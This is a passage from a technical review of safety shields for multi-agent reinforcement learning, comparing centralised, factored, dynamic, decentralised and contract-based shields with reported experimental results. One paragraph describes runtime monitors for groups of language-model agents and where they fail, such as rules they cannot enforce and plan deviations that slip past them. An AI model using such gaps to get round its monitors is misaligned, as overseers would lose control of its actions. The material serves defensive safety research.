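- **Neighbours on both sides.** Suppose a drone must keep moving. A neighbour on its left may leave it only actions to the right, and a neighbour on its right may leave it only actions to the left. Each pair has a safe action, but no action is safe for both pairs.
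- **Limits on the whole group.** If a bridge can carry two robots but not three, any two robots on it pass a check of pairs, and so do all the pairs among three.
- **Roles.** In Pressure Plate, the shield has to take into account which holder is standing on which plate. The distances between the agents do not contain this information.

When many agents interact in these ways at the same time, the model grows back towards its original size.

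### Whether collision avoidance escapes the problem

One might object that these difficulties matter little in practice, because a group of robots mostly has to avoid collisions, which takes very little knowledge. The safety specification is obvious, the model describes only how far a robot can travel in one step, and the recovery policy is to stop. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' work supports much of this argument. They suggest basing the shield for a team of search and rescue robots on a coarse map made from low-resolution satellite images. This map would not be enough to plan the mission, so the robots would still have to learn the details of the terrain.

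The objection is largely right for slow robots in open space under one shield. The 350-entry table is a complete solution for two such robots, and it stays correct however their policies change, because it controls both.

Without a common shield, the objection depends on the additional assumption that the other robots will not drive into a stationary one. In the narrow passage, the winning region was empty without this assumption and almost complete with it. The designer of one robot can easily write the assumption down but cannot make it true of the others. The table also does not help in choosing which robot should stop, and faster vehicles cannot rely on stopping immediately.

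Many harms in groups of agents involve no collisions. Of the six environments that Adalat and colleagues tested, only the line of cars has a safety rule about keeping vehicles apart. The other rules concern blocked queues, reserved routes, deadlocked trains, doors that must stay open and failed attempts to lift a load. Lifting the load takes two agents, and an agent that tries to lift it alone violates the rule. A mask that has to be safe whatever the teammate does must therefore forbid lifting, so the agents can never move the load.

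### Conflicting aims, new arrivals and different owners

The agents in Adalat and colleagues' study share an objective. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also consider agents with competing goals, and describe safety as an "emergent property" of the whole group. A centralised shield can enforce a safety rule on competing agents because it overrides any unsafe joint action regardless of their goals, but it has to select which agents' actions to change.

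If both agents in the first example propose action 1, the shield can replace (1, 1) with (1, 0) or (0, 1). ElSayed-Aly and colleagues designed their shield to change the actions of as few agents as possible, but both corrections change one agent's action. Agents that share a reward would prefer (1, 0), which earns more. If each agent has its own reward, they may prefer different corrections, and the safety specification does not determine which one to use. Always making the same choice could also affect what the agents learn. If the shield always stops B when both robots try to enter cell 5, A loses nothing by heading there every time, and B may never get to enter the cell even though the robots never collide.

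Brorholt and colleagues point out that learned agents do not always act optimally, so designers may not be able to predict competing agents by assuming that they act in their own interest. The field of rational verification relies on this assumption. It checks only how a system behaves in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing its own policy alone. The assumption is least suitable during training, when agents are still exploring.

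Shields also have trouble with agents that arrive unannounced. Adalat and colleagues prove their guarantee for agents that all obey the same set of promises, which a program has checked as a whole before training. The agents can switch to another checked set only between episodes. If a fifth robot drives into the hall in the middle of an episode, it is not bound by those promises, so the proof does not cover its actions. A centralised shield built for four robots also has no place in its state for a fifth. A shield that checks robots in pairs is easier to extend if it can detect the newcomer, but it still cannot stop a robot it does not control.

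Robots that belong to different companies may not share a shield, even if they have encountered each other before, because a company may refuse to reveal its robots' policies or to let outside software override them. The designer of a shield must then choose between a model fitted to the other robots' observed behavior, which may become inaccurate, and a worst-case model, which may make the shield block every action. As a compromise, robots with different owners could follow common rules, as drivers who have never met do on the road. A guarantee would still require evidence that every owner's robots follow those rules.

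### Harmful combinations that nobody listed

Suppose three robots drive onto a bridge that can carry only two, and the safety specification omits the weight limit. A designer who reviews each robot's actions separately will find nothing wrong with driving onto the bridge. Four agents with five actions each have only 20 individual actions to review, but 625 joint actions in every joint state.

The search for losing states starts from the specification, so it can find an unexpected route to a listed harm but not a harm missing from the list. Even a perfect model of the robots' movements and unlimited computing time would not reveal the danger, because the missing knowledge is about what counts as harm. A single-agent specification can have such gaps too, but a specification for a group can have many more because there are more combinations to cover.

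Recent monitors for groups of language-model agents, programs in which a large language model decides which messages to send and which software tools to use, need similar information. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs a fixed set of rules, a way to intercept every relevant action, and correct information about users' roles, approvals, sensitive data and which events influenced which others. It can block an email whose contents depend on both an untrusted document and a secret file, even if reading either document and sending an email would each be harmless alone. It cannot enforce a necessary condition that the rules omit. In a test with five agents that researched drug safety, 15 unmonitored runs produced 40 unauthorised database queries. The monitor prevented all such queries, and the agents still answered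 every question correctly. The monitor in *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from written policies, which a program translates into logical rules in advance. A language model then judges whether the statements in those rules are true, for example whether a message contains sensitive information, so the monitor can make wrong decisions when the model is mistaken. The monitor in *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) is given a list of the agents, the resources they share, the channels between them and the types of message that each channel may carry. Before the agents start work, a model checker also searches their plan for deadlocks, within set limits on its size. However, the monitor does not enforce the order of the steps in the plan, and 8.8% of the monitored runs still ended in deadlock because agents departed from that order.

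## One shield for all agents, and shields divided by region

A shield does not have to predict what the agents will learn if it receives every agent's chosen action before any takes effect. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used this idea for what they describe as the first multi-agent reinforcement learning with safety guarantees. They designed a centralised shield, which monitors the whole group, and factored shields, which each monitor one region of the environment.

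### The centralised shield

The designer computes a centralised shield by solving a safety game, as for a single agent, but all the agents together form one player, so no learning agent counts as an opponent. The environment supplies an observation and the group chooses a joint action. In the narrow passage from the previous section, robot A had no winning region because robot B might do anything. If one shield controls both robots, every state without a collision is winning, because the shield can always make both robots stay where they are.

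When the shield corrects an unsafe joint action, it changes as few agents' actions as possible, and each agent whose action it changes receives a fixed penalty.

In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' two-agent example from the previous section, a blue agent is in cell 3 of a six-cell corridor and an orange agent is in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay, and earns 10 points for reaching either end of the corridor. Of the nine joint actions, written with blue's action first, three lead to a collision: (stay, left), (right, stay) and (right, left).

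If the agents propose (stay, left), the shield sends (stay, stay) instead, and the orange agent loses one point. Two other safe corrections, (stay, right) and (left, left), also change only one action. The second would let the orange agent move as proposed and penalise the blue agent for being in the way.

If the agents propose (right, left), they would swap places. Stopping only one does not help, because the other would still run into it. Away from the ends of the corridor, the only safe corrections that change a single action are (left, left) and (right, right), in which one agent turns round and the other follows it. Because the shield must change as few actions as possible, it reverses one agent and leaves the other alone instead of stopping both, which would change two actions.

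A centralised shield can keep every safe joint action available, so Adalat and colleagues use a learner with a central policy and a central shield as an upper benchmark for the reward that separately shielded agents might reach.

The drawback of a single shield is that the size of the game makes it hard to compute. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute centralised shields for more than two agents on their grid maps. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute one for a line of three cars, of which the shield controlled two. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete and on course to take more than 16 days. When they reduced the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 metres to 50, the computation took 78 minutes. Computing separate shields for the same reduced problem took 3 seconds.

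### Shields for separate regions

A factored shield monitors whichever agents are in its region. In the corridor, a west shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and an east shield cells 4 to 6. Cells 3 and 4 are then border states, where an agent can cross from one region to the other. When an agent tries to cross, the algorithm turns its move into a request to leave one shield and a request to join the other.

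Each time step has three phases:

1. The algorithm works out which shield, or which two shields, are responsible for each agent.
2. Each shield checks the actions and requests in its region and replaces any unsafe ones with safe ones, such as "stay".
3. The algorithm compares the results. An agent crosses a border only if one shield lets it leave and the other lets it join. Otherwise it takes a default action, which in this example is also "stay".

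Suppose the blue agent stays in cell 3 and the orange agent tries to move there from cell 4. The east shield lets the orange agent leave, but the west shield blocks it from entering because both agents would then be in cell 3. The orange agent therefore stays in cell 4.

This could endanger a third agent that was moving from cell 5 into cell 4 at the same time. Each shield therefore has to assume that any request to leave may fail. The east shield holds the third agent in cell 5 until the orange agent has gone, whereas a centralised shield could let all three agents move one cell to the left in a single step.

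In return, the games become much smaller. On a nine-by-nine map, four agents have 81⁴, or about 43 million, joint positions. If each shield covers a block of three by three cells, it only has to distinguish ten positions for each agent: the nine cells and "outside". Even a shield that can take all four agents at once then has only 10⁴ = 10,000 joint positions. Nine such shields cover the map, and a larger map needs more shields of the same size.

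Brorholt and colleagues object that the saving depends on very few agents ever interacting. If eight agents can gather in one region, its shield must cover 10⁸ combinations. The designer can lower the maximum number of agents allowed in each region, but then some agents may have to wait outside.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew the regions by hand, using their knowledge of each problem, and left automatic division to future work. The designer also has to choose a default action that is safe wherever an agent may be refused entry to a region. "Stay" works in a grid world, but a vehicle that needs 20 metres to stop would have to be told at least 20 metres before the border whether it may cross.

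### Collisions with and without shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on four grid maps where two agents had to reach separate targets. An agent earned 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 for each valid move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The agents used CQ-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns on its own except where their paths conflict, where it also considers the other agent. The factored shields covered blocks of three by three cells.

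The table gives averages over 10 training runs. Each run had 1,000 training episodes and 10 evaluation episodes, in which the agents still explored 5% of the time. The figures in the last three columns are for no shield, a centralised shield and factored shields, in that order.

| Map | Shortest route | Steps taken | Reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 / 7.0 / 7.3 | 89.5 / 93.9 / 93.7 | 0.4 / 0 / 0 |
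| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 / 12.1 / 13.2 | 89.0 / 88.4 / 84.9 | 0.2 / 0 / 0 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 / 28.4 / 30.0 | 30.4 / 73.9 / 38.0 | 0.9 / 0 / 0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 / 12.0 / 14.0 | 84.8 / 88.4 / 83.8 | 0.3 / 0 / 0 |

The shielded agents had no collisions during training either. With the centralised shield, they also earned more reward than unshielded agents on three of the four maps. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that unsafe actions can destabilise learning, so removing them may help.

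On every map, agents took between 0.3 and 2 more steps with factored shields than with the centralised shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute such losses to the delay when agents switch shields. On the MIT map, agents with factored shields also earned about half as much reward, although the researchers consider the two sets of policies similar in quality. Those agents took only 1.6 more steps, and each step loses 1 point, so delay alone cannot explain the 36-point gap.

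ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tested whether a larger penalty for collisions could replace the shield. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the other, no penalty reliably prevented collisions, and the agents took many more steps as the penalty rose. On two maps, MIT and SUNY, they learned to give up on their targets to avoid the risk of a collision. CQ-learning did better, with collisions falling quickly under a fairly small penalty, but never reliably to zero.

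An unshielded algorithm can still do well on a particular map. With the standard penalty of 30 points, independent Q-learning had no collisions on the MIT map and earned 77.3 points, more than CQ-learning with either kind of shield. But it averaged 72.6 collisions on the SUNY map.

In a further test, four agents crossed an open space to reach targets on the other side. They used MADDPG, an algorithm based on neural networks in which each agent also learns to predict the others' actions. A centralised shield was not feasible for four agents. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in a layout called "cross" (roughly once in every 100 episodes) and about 14,419 times in one called "antipodal", averaged over 10 runs. Agents with factored shields never collided in either layout. Their reward was similar to the unshielded agents' in "cross" and lower in "antipodal".

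All the shields took less than two minutes to compute on an ordinary computer. The agents moved on a grid, or between positions 0.1 units apart in the open space, so the shields' models could match the simulators exactly. The experiments therefore do not show what happens when a model is slightly wrong.

### Switching only some agents to recovery

Robots that need time to brake require a recovery policy instead of a default action. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, extended model predictive shielding to groups of such robots. A shield of this kind simulates the recovery policy from the next state before it lets a learned action through. If it treats the whole group as one large robot, everyone has to brake whenever one robot does. Zhang and colleagues' shield looks for a smaller set of robots to switch to recovery:

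1. It simulates one step in which every robot follows its learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates all the robots braking. It lists every robot that would hit something or would not come to rest within the simulated time.
3. If the list is empty, the robots carry out the step. Otherwise, the shield switches the listed robots to recovery for this step and simulates again.

If the simulation still fails but there are no new robots to switch, all the robots brake.

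The shield has to repeat this process because braking can create new dangers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the middle robot of three is heading for an obstacle. The shield makes it brake, but the robot on the right would then run into it, so in the next round the shield makes that robot brake too. The robot on the left can carry on.

With 20 robots, there are more than a million ways to choose which ones brake. This search needs at most 21 rounds, because each round either ends the search, switches at least one more robot to braking, or makes them all brake. But it can stop more robots than necessary. If two robots are about to collide at a crossing, both fail the check and brake, even if one could have passed safely while the other waited.

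The proof of safety is the same kind of induction as for a single robot, and it allows arbitrary learned policies. Zhang and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and used the shield afterwards. The proof would also cover policies that keep changing, because it relies on them only for the next step, which the shield can compute.

The proof relies far more on the model. The model must be exact and deterministic, as in the single-robot version, but it must now cover every robot. Every robot must also brake when the shield requires it.

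Zhang and colleagues tested the method with three or four robots and three or four obstacles, over 500 episodes. With four of each, a robot without a shield stayed safe for the whole episode less than half the time, even though it had been trained with a penalty for collisions. With either the new shield or one that made all the robots brake together, every robot stayed safe in every episode.

The robots reached their goals much more often with the new shield than when they all braked together, in many cases about ten times as often. Three robots reached their goals almost as often as they did without a shield, but four did so much less often, probably because they met more often and spent more time braking. The comparison favours the unshielded robots, since a robot that collided on the way could still count as reaching its goal.

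### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders make agents wait even when there is plenty of room. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) lets the shields move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it could reach in the next k steps. When agents come close together, their shields merge into one that checks their joint actions, and it splits again when they move apart. The program computes a new shield whenever a group changes, an agent is about to leave the area its shield covers, or the k steps run out.

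In tests with four agents on grid maps, neither dynamic nor factored shields allowed any collisions. Agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps and earned more reward than those with factored shields, and eventually reached their targets about as quickly as agents without a shield.

Xiao and colleagues also tested 4, 8 and 12 agents with momentum in an unlimited open space, which fixed regions could not cover. In one task, some agents were adversaries of the others. The dynamic shields prevented all collisions in these tests, while 12 agents with only a penalty for collisions averaged between 26 and 44 collisions, depending on the task and algorithm. A method based on control barrier functions also prevented every collision. Its reward was about the same as the shields' with 4 agents and slightly lower with 12, though the ranges across runs overlapped.

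If all the agents gather in one place, the shields merge into one centralised shield, and the computation is as large as before. Looking only a few steps ahead reduces the computation but can miss a losing state. Xiao and colleagues claim that the agents are safe at every step, because a new shield always takes over from the old one. Brorholt and colleagues reply that looking only k steps ahead does not guarantee lasting safety.

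For example, the car from earlier in the report is already in a losing state at speed 4 with five free cells before the cliff. If it brakes, it covers three cells and then two, reaching the last free cell after two steps, so a shield with k = 2 finds no violation. On the third step the car goes over the edge, and a new shield cannot prevent it. Agents that can stop at once do not have this problem, but for other agents k has to be large enough to include a complete stop.

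Xiao and colleagues also tried replacing the supplied model of the dynamics with a small neural network trained on 300,000 simulated runs. With up to eight agents, the safety rate per time step stayed above 90%, so collisions could still occur in several steps out of every hundred. They acknowledge that errors in the learned model could undermine the guarantee.

### Knowledge and communication

These methods solve the coordination problem for agents that obey the shield, even if the agents keep learning. Dividing the shield reduces the computation only while agents are spread out. It also adds to what the designer has to supply:

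| Method | Supplied in advance | Information needed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised shield | Safety specification and a coarse model of the whole group | Every agent's state and chosen action |
| Factored shields | Specification and model for each region, the regions, a limit on agents per region and a safe default | States and actions within each region, and requests to cross borders |
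| Multi-agent model predictive shielding | Safe states, an exact model, a resting condition and a recovery policy | Every agent's state and next action |
| Dynamic shields | Specification, a model or the data to learn one, a rule for grouping agents and the look-ahead k | Every agent's position, and the states and actions within each group |

All of these methods still need a specification. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis describe this as a general limit of earlier multi-agent shielding, which worked only when an approximate model and a safety specification were known in advance.

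The methods also need a fast, reliable channel between agents and shields. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) criticise existing multi-agent shields for strong assumptions about communication and about how much of the environment the agents can observe. A centralised shield has to receive every agent's proposed action and return any corrections before the agents act. If that takes a tenth of a second, a robot travelling at 2 metres a second covers 20 centimetres, which the model has to allow for.

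Messages can also get lost. A robot that receives no answer could stop, but another robot may be close behind, with permission to move into the space the first robot was about to leave. To keep the guarantee, the designer would have to include unplanned stops in the shield's model, just as each factored shield allows for a failed request to leave. The robots would then have to stay farther apart.

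## Separate shields for agents that do not communicate

Agents can stay safe without communicating if each has its own shield and every combination of actions the shields allow is safe. A program coordinates the agents at design time by deciding which actions each may take in every situation. In the example where only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, the program could allow agent 1 both actions and agent 2 only action 0, so neither agent would need to know what the other is about to do.

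### Two conditions for separate shields

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis give two reasons why a centralised shield needs communication, and use each reason to derive a condition for separate shields.

An agent's safe actions can depend on what the others choose in the same step. For example, if the number of agents that pick a certain action must be even, no agent can follow this rule without knowing the others' choices, unless they all agree on one joint action in advance. The set of allowed joint actions therefore has to be Cartesian, meaning that every combination of the agents' individually allowed actions must be safe.

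The other reason is that many shields keep an internal state, such as how long a valve has been open, which determines what they allow next. A centralised shield updates this state from the joint action, which no single agent can see. Suppose several agents each control a valve and can see how much water flows through every valve, but not whether the other valves are open. Water does not always flow through an open valve, so when agent 1 sees no flow at agent 2's valve, it cannot tell whether that valve is open or closed. The shield's state, and therefore the set of safe actions, may differ between the two cases. Melcer and colleagues call a shield unambiguous if every agent can always work out the shield's next state from its own observations.

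This method assumes that all agents receive the same safety-relevant observation, called a label. For collision avoidance, the label can be the agents' relative position. If each label belongs to only one state of the shield, the shield is automatically unambiguous.

### Splitting a centralised shield

A program could in principle search directly for a set of separate shields. Melcer and colleagues warn that this problem may be undecidable in some cases, meaning that no program could always finish with the right answer. The problem is closely related to older ones about controllers that act on different information. An agent's right action may depend on everything it has seen and on what the others might have seen, so there may be no limit on the memory a solution needs.

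They therefore compute a centralised shield first and then split it. If no centralised shield exists, separate shields can't exist, because together they would form a centralised one. If a centralised shield exists, the designer can always split it by fixing one safe joint action for each situation, but the agents would then have nothing left to learn.

Their algorithm starts from such a joint action and adds freedom step by step. For each state of the shield and each label, it does the following:

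1. It picks any safe joint action and gives each agent its own part of that action.
2. It goes through the agents in some order and tries to add each of the agent's other actions.
3. It keeps a new action only if every joint action that this would allow is safe, and if the agents could still work out the shield's next state.

In the pair example, suppose the algorithm starts from (0, 0) and tries agent 1 first. Giving agent 1 action 1 would add the joint action (1, 0), which is safe, so agent 1 now has both actions. Giving agent 2 action 1 would then add (0, 1) and (1, 1). Because (1, 1) is unsafe, agent 2 keeps only action 0. If the algorithm tries agent 2 first, agent 2 gets both actions and agent 1 keeps only action 0.

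Melcer and colleagues compare this to a right of way. The agent with lower priority has to accommodate anything the other may do, while the agent with higher priority must leave the other at least one safe action. The algorithm ignores rewards when it assigns priority. The pair gets the highest reward from (1, 0), which the shields allow only if agent 1 has priority. Melcer and colleagues suggest shuffling the order for each situation, which would spread priority between the agents but would not assign it where it yields the most reward.

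If the centralised shield is Cartesian and unambiguous, the algorithm produces separate shields that are as permissive as possible. Otherwise, the proof shows only that the shields are safe and allow at least one joint action in every situation.

### How much freedom the agents lose

In Melcer and colleagues' tests, the algorithm removed few of the joint actions that the centralised shield allowed. Two agents had to swap places on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used. Each agent had five actions, which made 25 joint actions. The centralised shield allowed 23.30 of them on average, and the separate shields allowed 22.07. These averages cover all states of the shield, including many in which the agents are too far apart to collide. Most of the loss occurs when the agents are close together, because only one of them may then enter a contested cell.

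The table shows results with random starting positions. The rewards are averages over 10 training runs, and the last column gives the number of violations in 100 test episodes by agents that trained without a shield. Agents with either type of shield had no violations.

| Map | Reward, centralised shield | Reward, separate shields | Reward, no shield | Violations, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
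| ISR | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| MIT | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| SUNY | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 0.4 |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither type of shield consistently does better and that the best result is generally within the margin of error. This conclusion is slightly too favourable to the separate shields. Agents with separate shields earned 8 points less on the Pentagon map and 5 points less on the SUNY map than agents with the centralised shield, and both differences are more than twice their standard error.

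The last column also makes the unshielded agents look safer than they were, because it covers only trained agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024) reports thousands of collisions during unshielded training and none for shielded agents.

In another task, two particles had to pass each other without colliding or drifting more than 10 units apart. They had momentum, so they could not stop at once. In one version, the agents observed only the particles' relative position, not their speed. Unshielded agents broke the safety rule about 116 times in 100 test episodes from random starts. The shields calculated the speed from successive positions and prevented every violation. Agents with separate shields earned 80.5 points and those with the centralised shield earned 70.8, although the separate shields allowed slightly fewer joint actions on average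 (20.81 compared with 21.67).

Separate shields remove the need for messages but do not make the centralised shield easier to compute. Splitting time grows only in proportion to the size of the centralised shield, but that size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. Even for two agents on a grid, the shield had 71,130 states before the program removed duplicates and states that the agents could never reach. Adding momentum raised this to 170,348. The whole process took under six minutes for the grid, and the same shield worked on all four maps because it used only relative positions.

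### Agents that see different things

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops the assumption that agents share a label, which fails for two robots on opposite sides of a wall. Each agent's shield is now a table that lists the allowed actions for every observation the agent can receive.

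The difficulty is that one observation may fit several states of the environment, and the allowed actions must be safe in all of them. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in state A and opposite actions in state B. Agent 1 can tell the states apart and agent 2 cannot. In each state there are two ways to assign safe actions:

| State | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agent 1 plays 0, agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 1 plays 1, agent 2 plays 1 |
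| B | Agent 1 plays 0, agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 1 plays 1, agent 2 plays 0 |

If the designer picks option 1 for both states, agent 2 must play 0 in A and 1 in B, which it cannot do. Option 1 for A and option 2 for B works, because agent 2 always plays 0 and agent 1 adapts. Two of the four combinations work.

A simple algorithm that picks an option for each state independently may therefore fail even though a solution exists. Trying every combination is impractical, because 100 states with two options each give about 10³⁰ combinations.

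Melcer and colleagues hand the choice to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions. One set of variables records which option each state uses, and another records which actions each agent may take after each observation. The conditions are:

- Every state uses at least one of its options.
- If a state uses an option that excludes an action for some agent, that agent may not take the action after any observation it could receive in that state.
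- Every observation leaves the agent at least one action.

The problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case, and this one sometimes fails to find a shield even though one may exist. It can help to let each agent's table depend on its last few observations as well as the current one, but this makes the solver's problem much larger.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) tests the method in a task called Flashlight. Each agent normally sees others only one cell away. It can switch on a light that extends its view to five cells, but the light then takes several steps to recharge. Just after using the light, an agent knows roughly where the other agent is, so its shield can be permissive. With each step after that, the other agent could be in more places, so the shield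 has to become stricter.

The table gives the average reward in Flashlight. The last column counts the violations by unshielded agents in 100 test episodes; shielded agents again had none.

| Grid | Recharge time | Separate, current observation | Separate, one earlier observation too | Centralised | No shield | Violations, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 3 | −0.6 | 77.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 4.6 |
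| 6 by 6 | 4 | −52.3 | 74.5 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 5.6 |
| 6 by 6 | 5 | −53.6 | 58.3 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 4.1 |
| 6 by 6 | 6 | −59.2 | 40.3 | 80.4 | 83.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 by 10 | 2 | −49.9 | 48.5 | 38.3 | 20.4 | 32.7 |
| 10 by 10 | 3 | −51.3 | 52.4 | 29.7 | 26.4 | 9.5 |

Without memory, the separate shields kept the agents safe but made them almost useless. On the smaller grid, remembering one observation closed about 92% of the gap to the centralised shield's reward when the recharge time was three steps, and about 71% when it was six. On the larger grid, the agents with memory earned more than the others, though Melcer and colleagues caution that rewards varied widely between runs.

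The solver also outperformed the simple algorithm on the ISR map when agents could see each other only within two cells. Agents earned 81.0 points with the solver's shields and 75.7 with the simple algorithm's. The 2022 method could not produce shields for this task. Unshielded agents committed about 141 violations in 100 episodes.

### Shields that follow a written plan

A short memory of observations does not help an agent that always sees the same thing. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, April 2026) describes two "blind" agents that must reach their targets on a tiny grid without ending up in the same cell. Their observations never change, so a table that maps observations to allowed actions would have to allow the same actions at every step.

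Yang and Yoshida's solution is a small language in which the designer specifies which states the group may enter next. An instruction can require the next state to lie in a given set, choose between two continuations according to the current state, or repeat. For the blind agents, the designer writes a sequence of three positions that takes both agents to their targets. A program compiles this plan into a local shield for each agent. Each shield tracks every situation the group could be in, including the group's place in the plan, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. Each blind agent can then follow the plan by counting steps.

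Two general plans were tested on random grids with agents that chose at random from their allowed actions. The strict plan required every next state to be free of collisions. The flexible plan distinguished between situations according to what the agents could jointly observe. On four-by-four grids with nine obstacles, two unshielded agents collided in 72.7% of runs, while agents using either plan never collided. When the agents could see one cell in each direction, both reached their targets in 90.6% of runs with the flexible plan but only 5.5% with the strict plan, which often kept them in place.

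The flexible plan sometimes left a local shield with no action that it could guarantee to be safe. On a grid of the same size, this happened in 41.4% of runs with three agents that could see one cell, and in 2.2% when they could see two. These shields would need a recovery policy for such moments, unlike the shields of Melcer and colleagues, which always have an action available. The tests also counted a collision only when two agents ended a step in the same cell, so agents could swap places freely, although a swap would be a crash in the narrow passage described earlier.

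### Promises in a fixed order

These methods of splitting or compiling a shield all start from a model of the whole group. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by computing each agent's shield separately, using a small model of only what that agent can observe. The agents' safety then depends on stated guarantees about how they will behave.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists have long used to verify large programs in parts. The designer puts the agents in order and assigns each one a guarantee, φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ. Together, the guarantees must imply the safety rule for the whole group. The shield of agent i must enforce φᵢ and may assume that φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁ hold. The first shield can assume nothing about the other agents, so it must work whatever they do. Once that shield exists, φ₁ is guaranteed to hold, so the designer can assume it when building the shield for agent 2,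 and so on for the remaining agents.

In the earlier example of a line of cars, the order runs from back to front. Each car guarantees a safe gap ahead of it and relies on the same guarantee from the cars behind. The leading car is part of the environment and guarantees nothing, so the shield of the car behind it must allow for any possible acceleration by the leader.

Each shield covers only two speeds and one gap, however many cars are in the line. This is why the separate shields in the previous section took seconds to compute, while the centralised one took more than an hour. The same shield serves all nine controlled cars in a line of ten, and computing it for gaps of up to 200 metres took 6.5 seconds.

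Brorholt and colleagues' other example is a chemical plant with ten storage units, each controlled by one agent. No unit may hold 50 litres or more, and units 9 and 10, which supply the plant's customers, must never run empty. Each open pipe carries between 2.15 and 3.15 litres a second, varying at random. Unit 9 may have to supply two pipes at once, which can together take 6.3 litres a second. Its outside provider may deliver only 2.15, so unit 9's agent cannot ensure on its own that the unit never runs empty. With all three input pipes open, the unit receives at least 6.45 litres a second, but two of those pipes come from other units, which might be empty.

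The solution is to require more than the safety rule does. Every unit must guarantee that it never runs empty, even if it does not supply a customer. Units 1 to 3 buy all their material from outside, so they can guarantee this without relying on other units. Units 4 and 5 depend on units 1 to 3, and the chain continues to units 9 and 10. The plant has about 3.5 billion joint actions, too many to compute a centralised shield, but the separate shields took less than a second to compute.

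Promises also make learning easier. If no car can be hit from behind, each car's experience depends only on the traffic ahead of it. The agents can then learn one at a time from front to back, and each new learner faces cars whose policies no longer change. This avoids the non-stationary environment that makes learning in groups difficult. In the line of ten cars, where the goal is to keep the total distance between cars small, agents trained this way reached a total of 26,435. A single shielded policy for all nine cars reached about 72,000, hardly better than random driving. One group of unshielded agents trained with MAPPO, an algorithm whose agents share a critic during training, reached 16,854 by driving very close together and risking a crash.

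The order matters because guarantees that depend on each other can all fail together. In the pair example, suppose each agent's shield is designed on the assumption that the other will prevent (1, 1). Then neither shield blocks action 1, and the pair can still choose (1, 1), even though each shield meets its guarantee if the other does. Brorholt and colleagues prevent this by allowing an agent to rely only on agents earlier in the order. Their method therefore cannot handle problems in which two agents each need something from the other.

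The designer also has to write the promises by hand. Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art". They found natural choices in both their examples and suggest that a program could search for promises by trial and error.

### Promises checked together

Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises and let a program search for them. They define a contract as a set of promises, one per agent, each written as a formula in the same temporal logic as the water tank's specification. For the pair, a contract could contain the promise "agent 2 always plays 0".

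A program certifies a contract if it passes two tests. The promises must together imply the group's safety rule, and the agents must be able to keep all of them at once from the starting state. For the second test, the program works with states that combine the state of the environment with the status of every promise. It starts with the set W₀ of all such states and shrinks it in rounds:

Wₖ₊₁ is the set of states in which no promise is broken and the agents have nonempty action masks R₁, …, Rₙ such that every joint action in R₁ × … × Rₙ leads only to states in Wₖ.

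The program stops when a round removes nothing. The remaining states form the greatest fixed point, the largest set that the agents never have to leave. If this set contains the starting state, the contract passes and the masks become the agents' shields.

This makes circular promises safe because no promise is assumed without being checked. In the pair example, masks that allowed both agents both actions would fail, because the program would check every combination, including (1, 1). Masks that allowed agent 1 both actions and agent 2 only action 0 would pass. At run time, each agent needs enough information to work out its own mask, a requirement similar to Melcer and colleagues' second condition. It does not need to know the others' masks.

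In Pressure Plate, where two holders stand on plates to keep doors open for a runner, the rule that the runner must have a way back becomes, for each door k:

G((¬Z ∧ (Iₖ ∨ Aₖ)) → Bₖ)

Here Z means that the team has reached the goal, Iₖ that the runner is in door k, Aₖ that it has passed the door, and Bₖ that it can still get back to the near side.

The certified contract assigns the safety rule to the runner. Each holder must not leave its plate before the team reaches the goal. Once a holder's mask excludes leaving, the door will stay open behind the runner, so the runner's mask can include the doorway.

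### Choosing between certified contracts

Several contracts may be safe and still lead to very different rewards, as the pair example shows. Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of certified contracts before training and let the agents try them out. A bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, picks one contract for each block of 5 or 10 episodes. Once it has tried them all, it picks the contract with the highest value of

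average recent reward + β √(log(1 + N) / N꜀),

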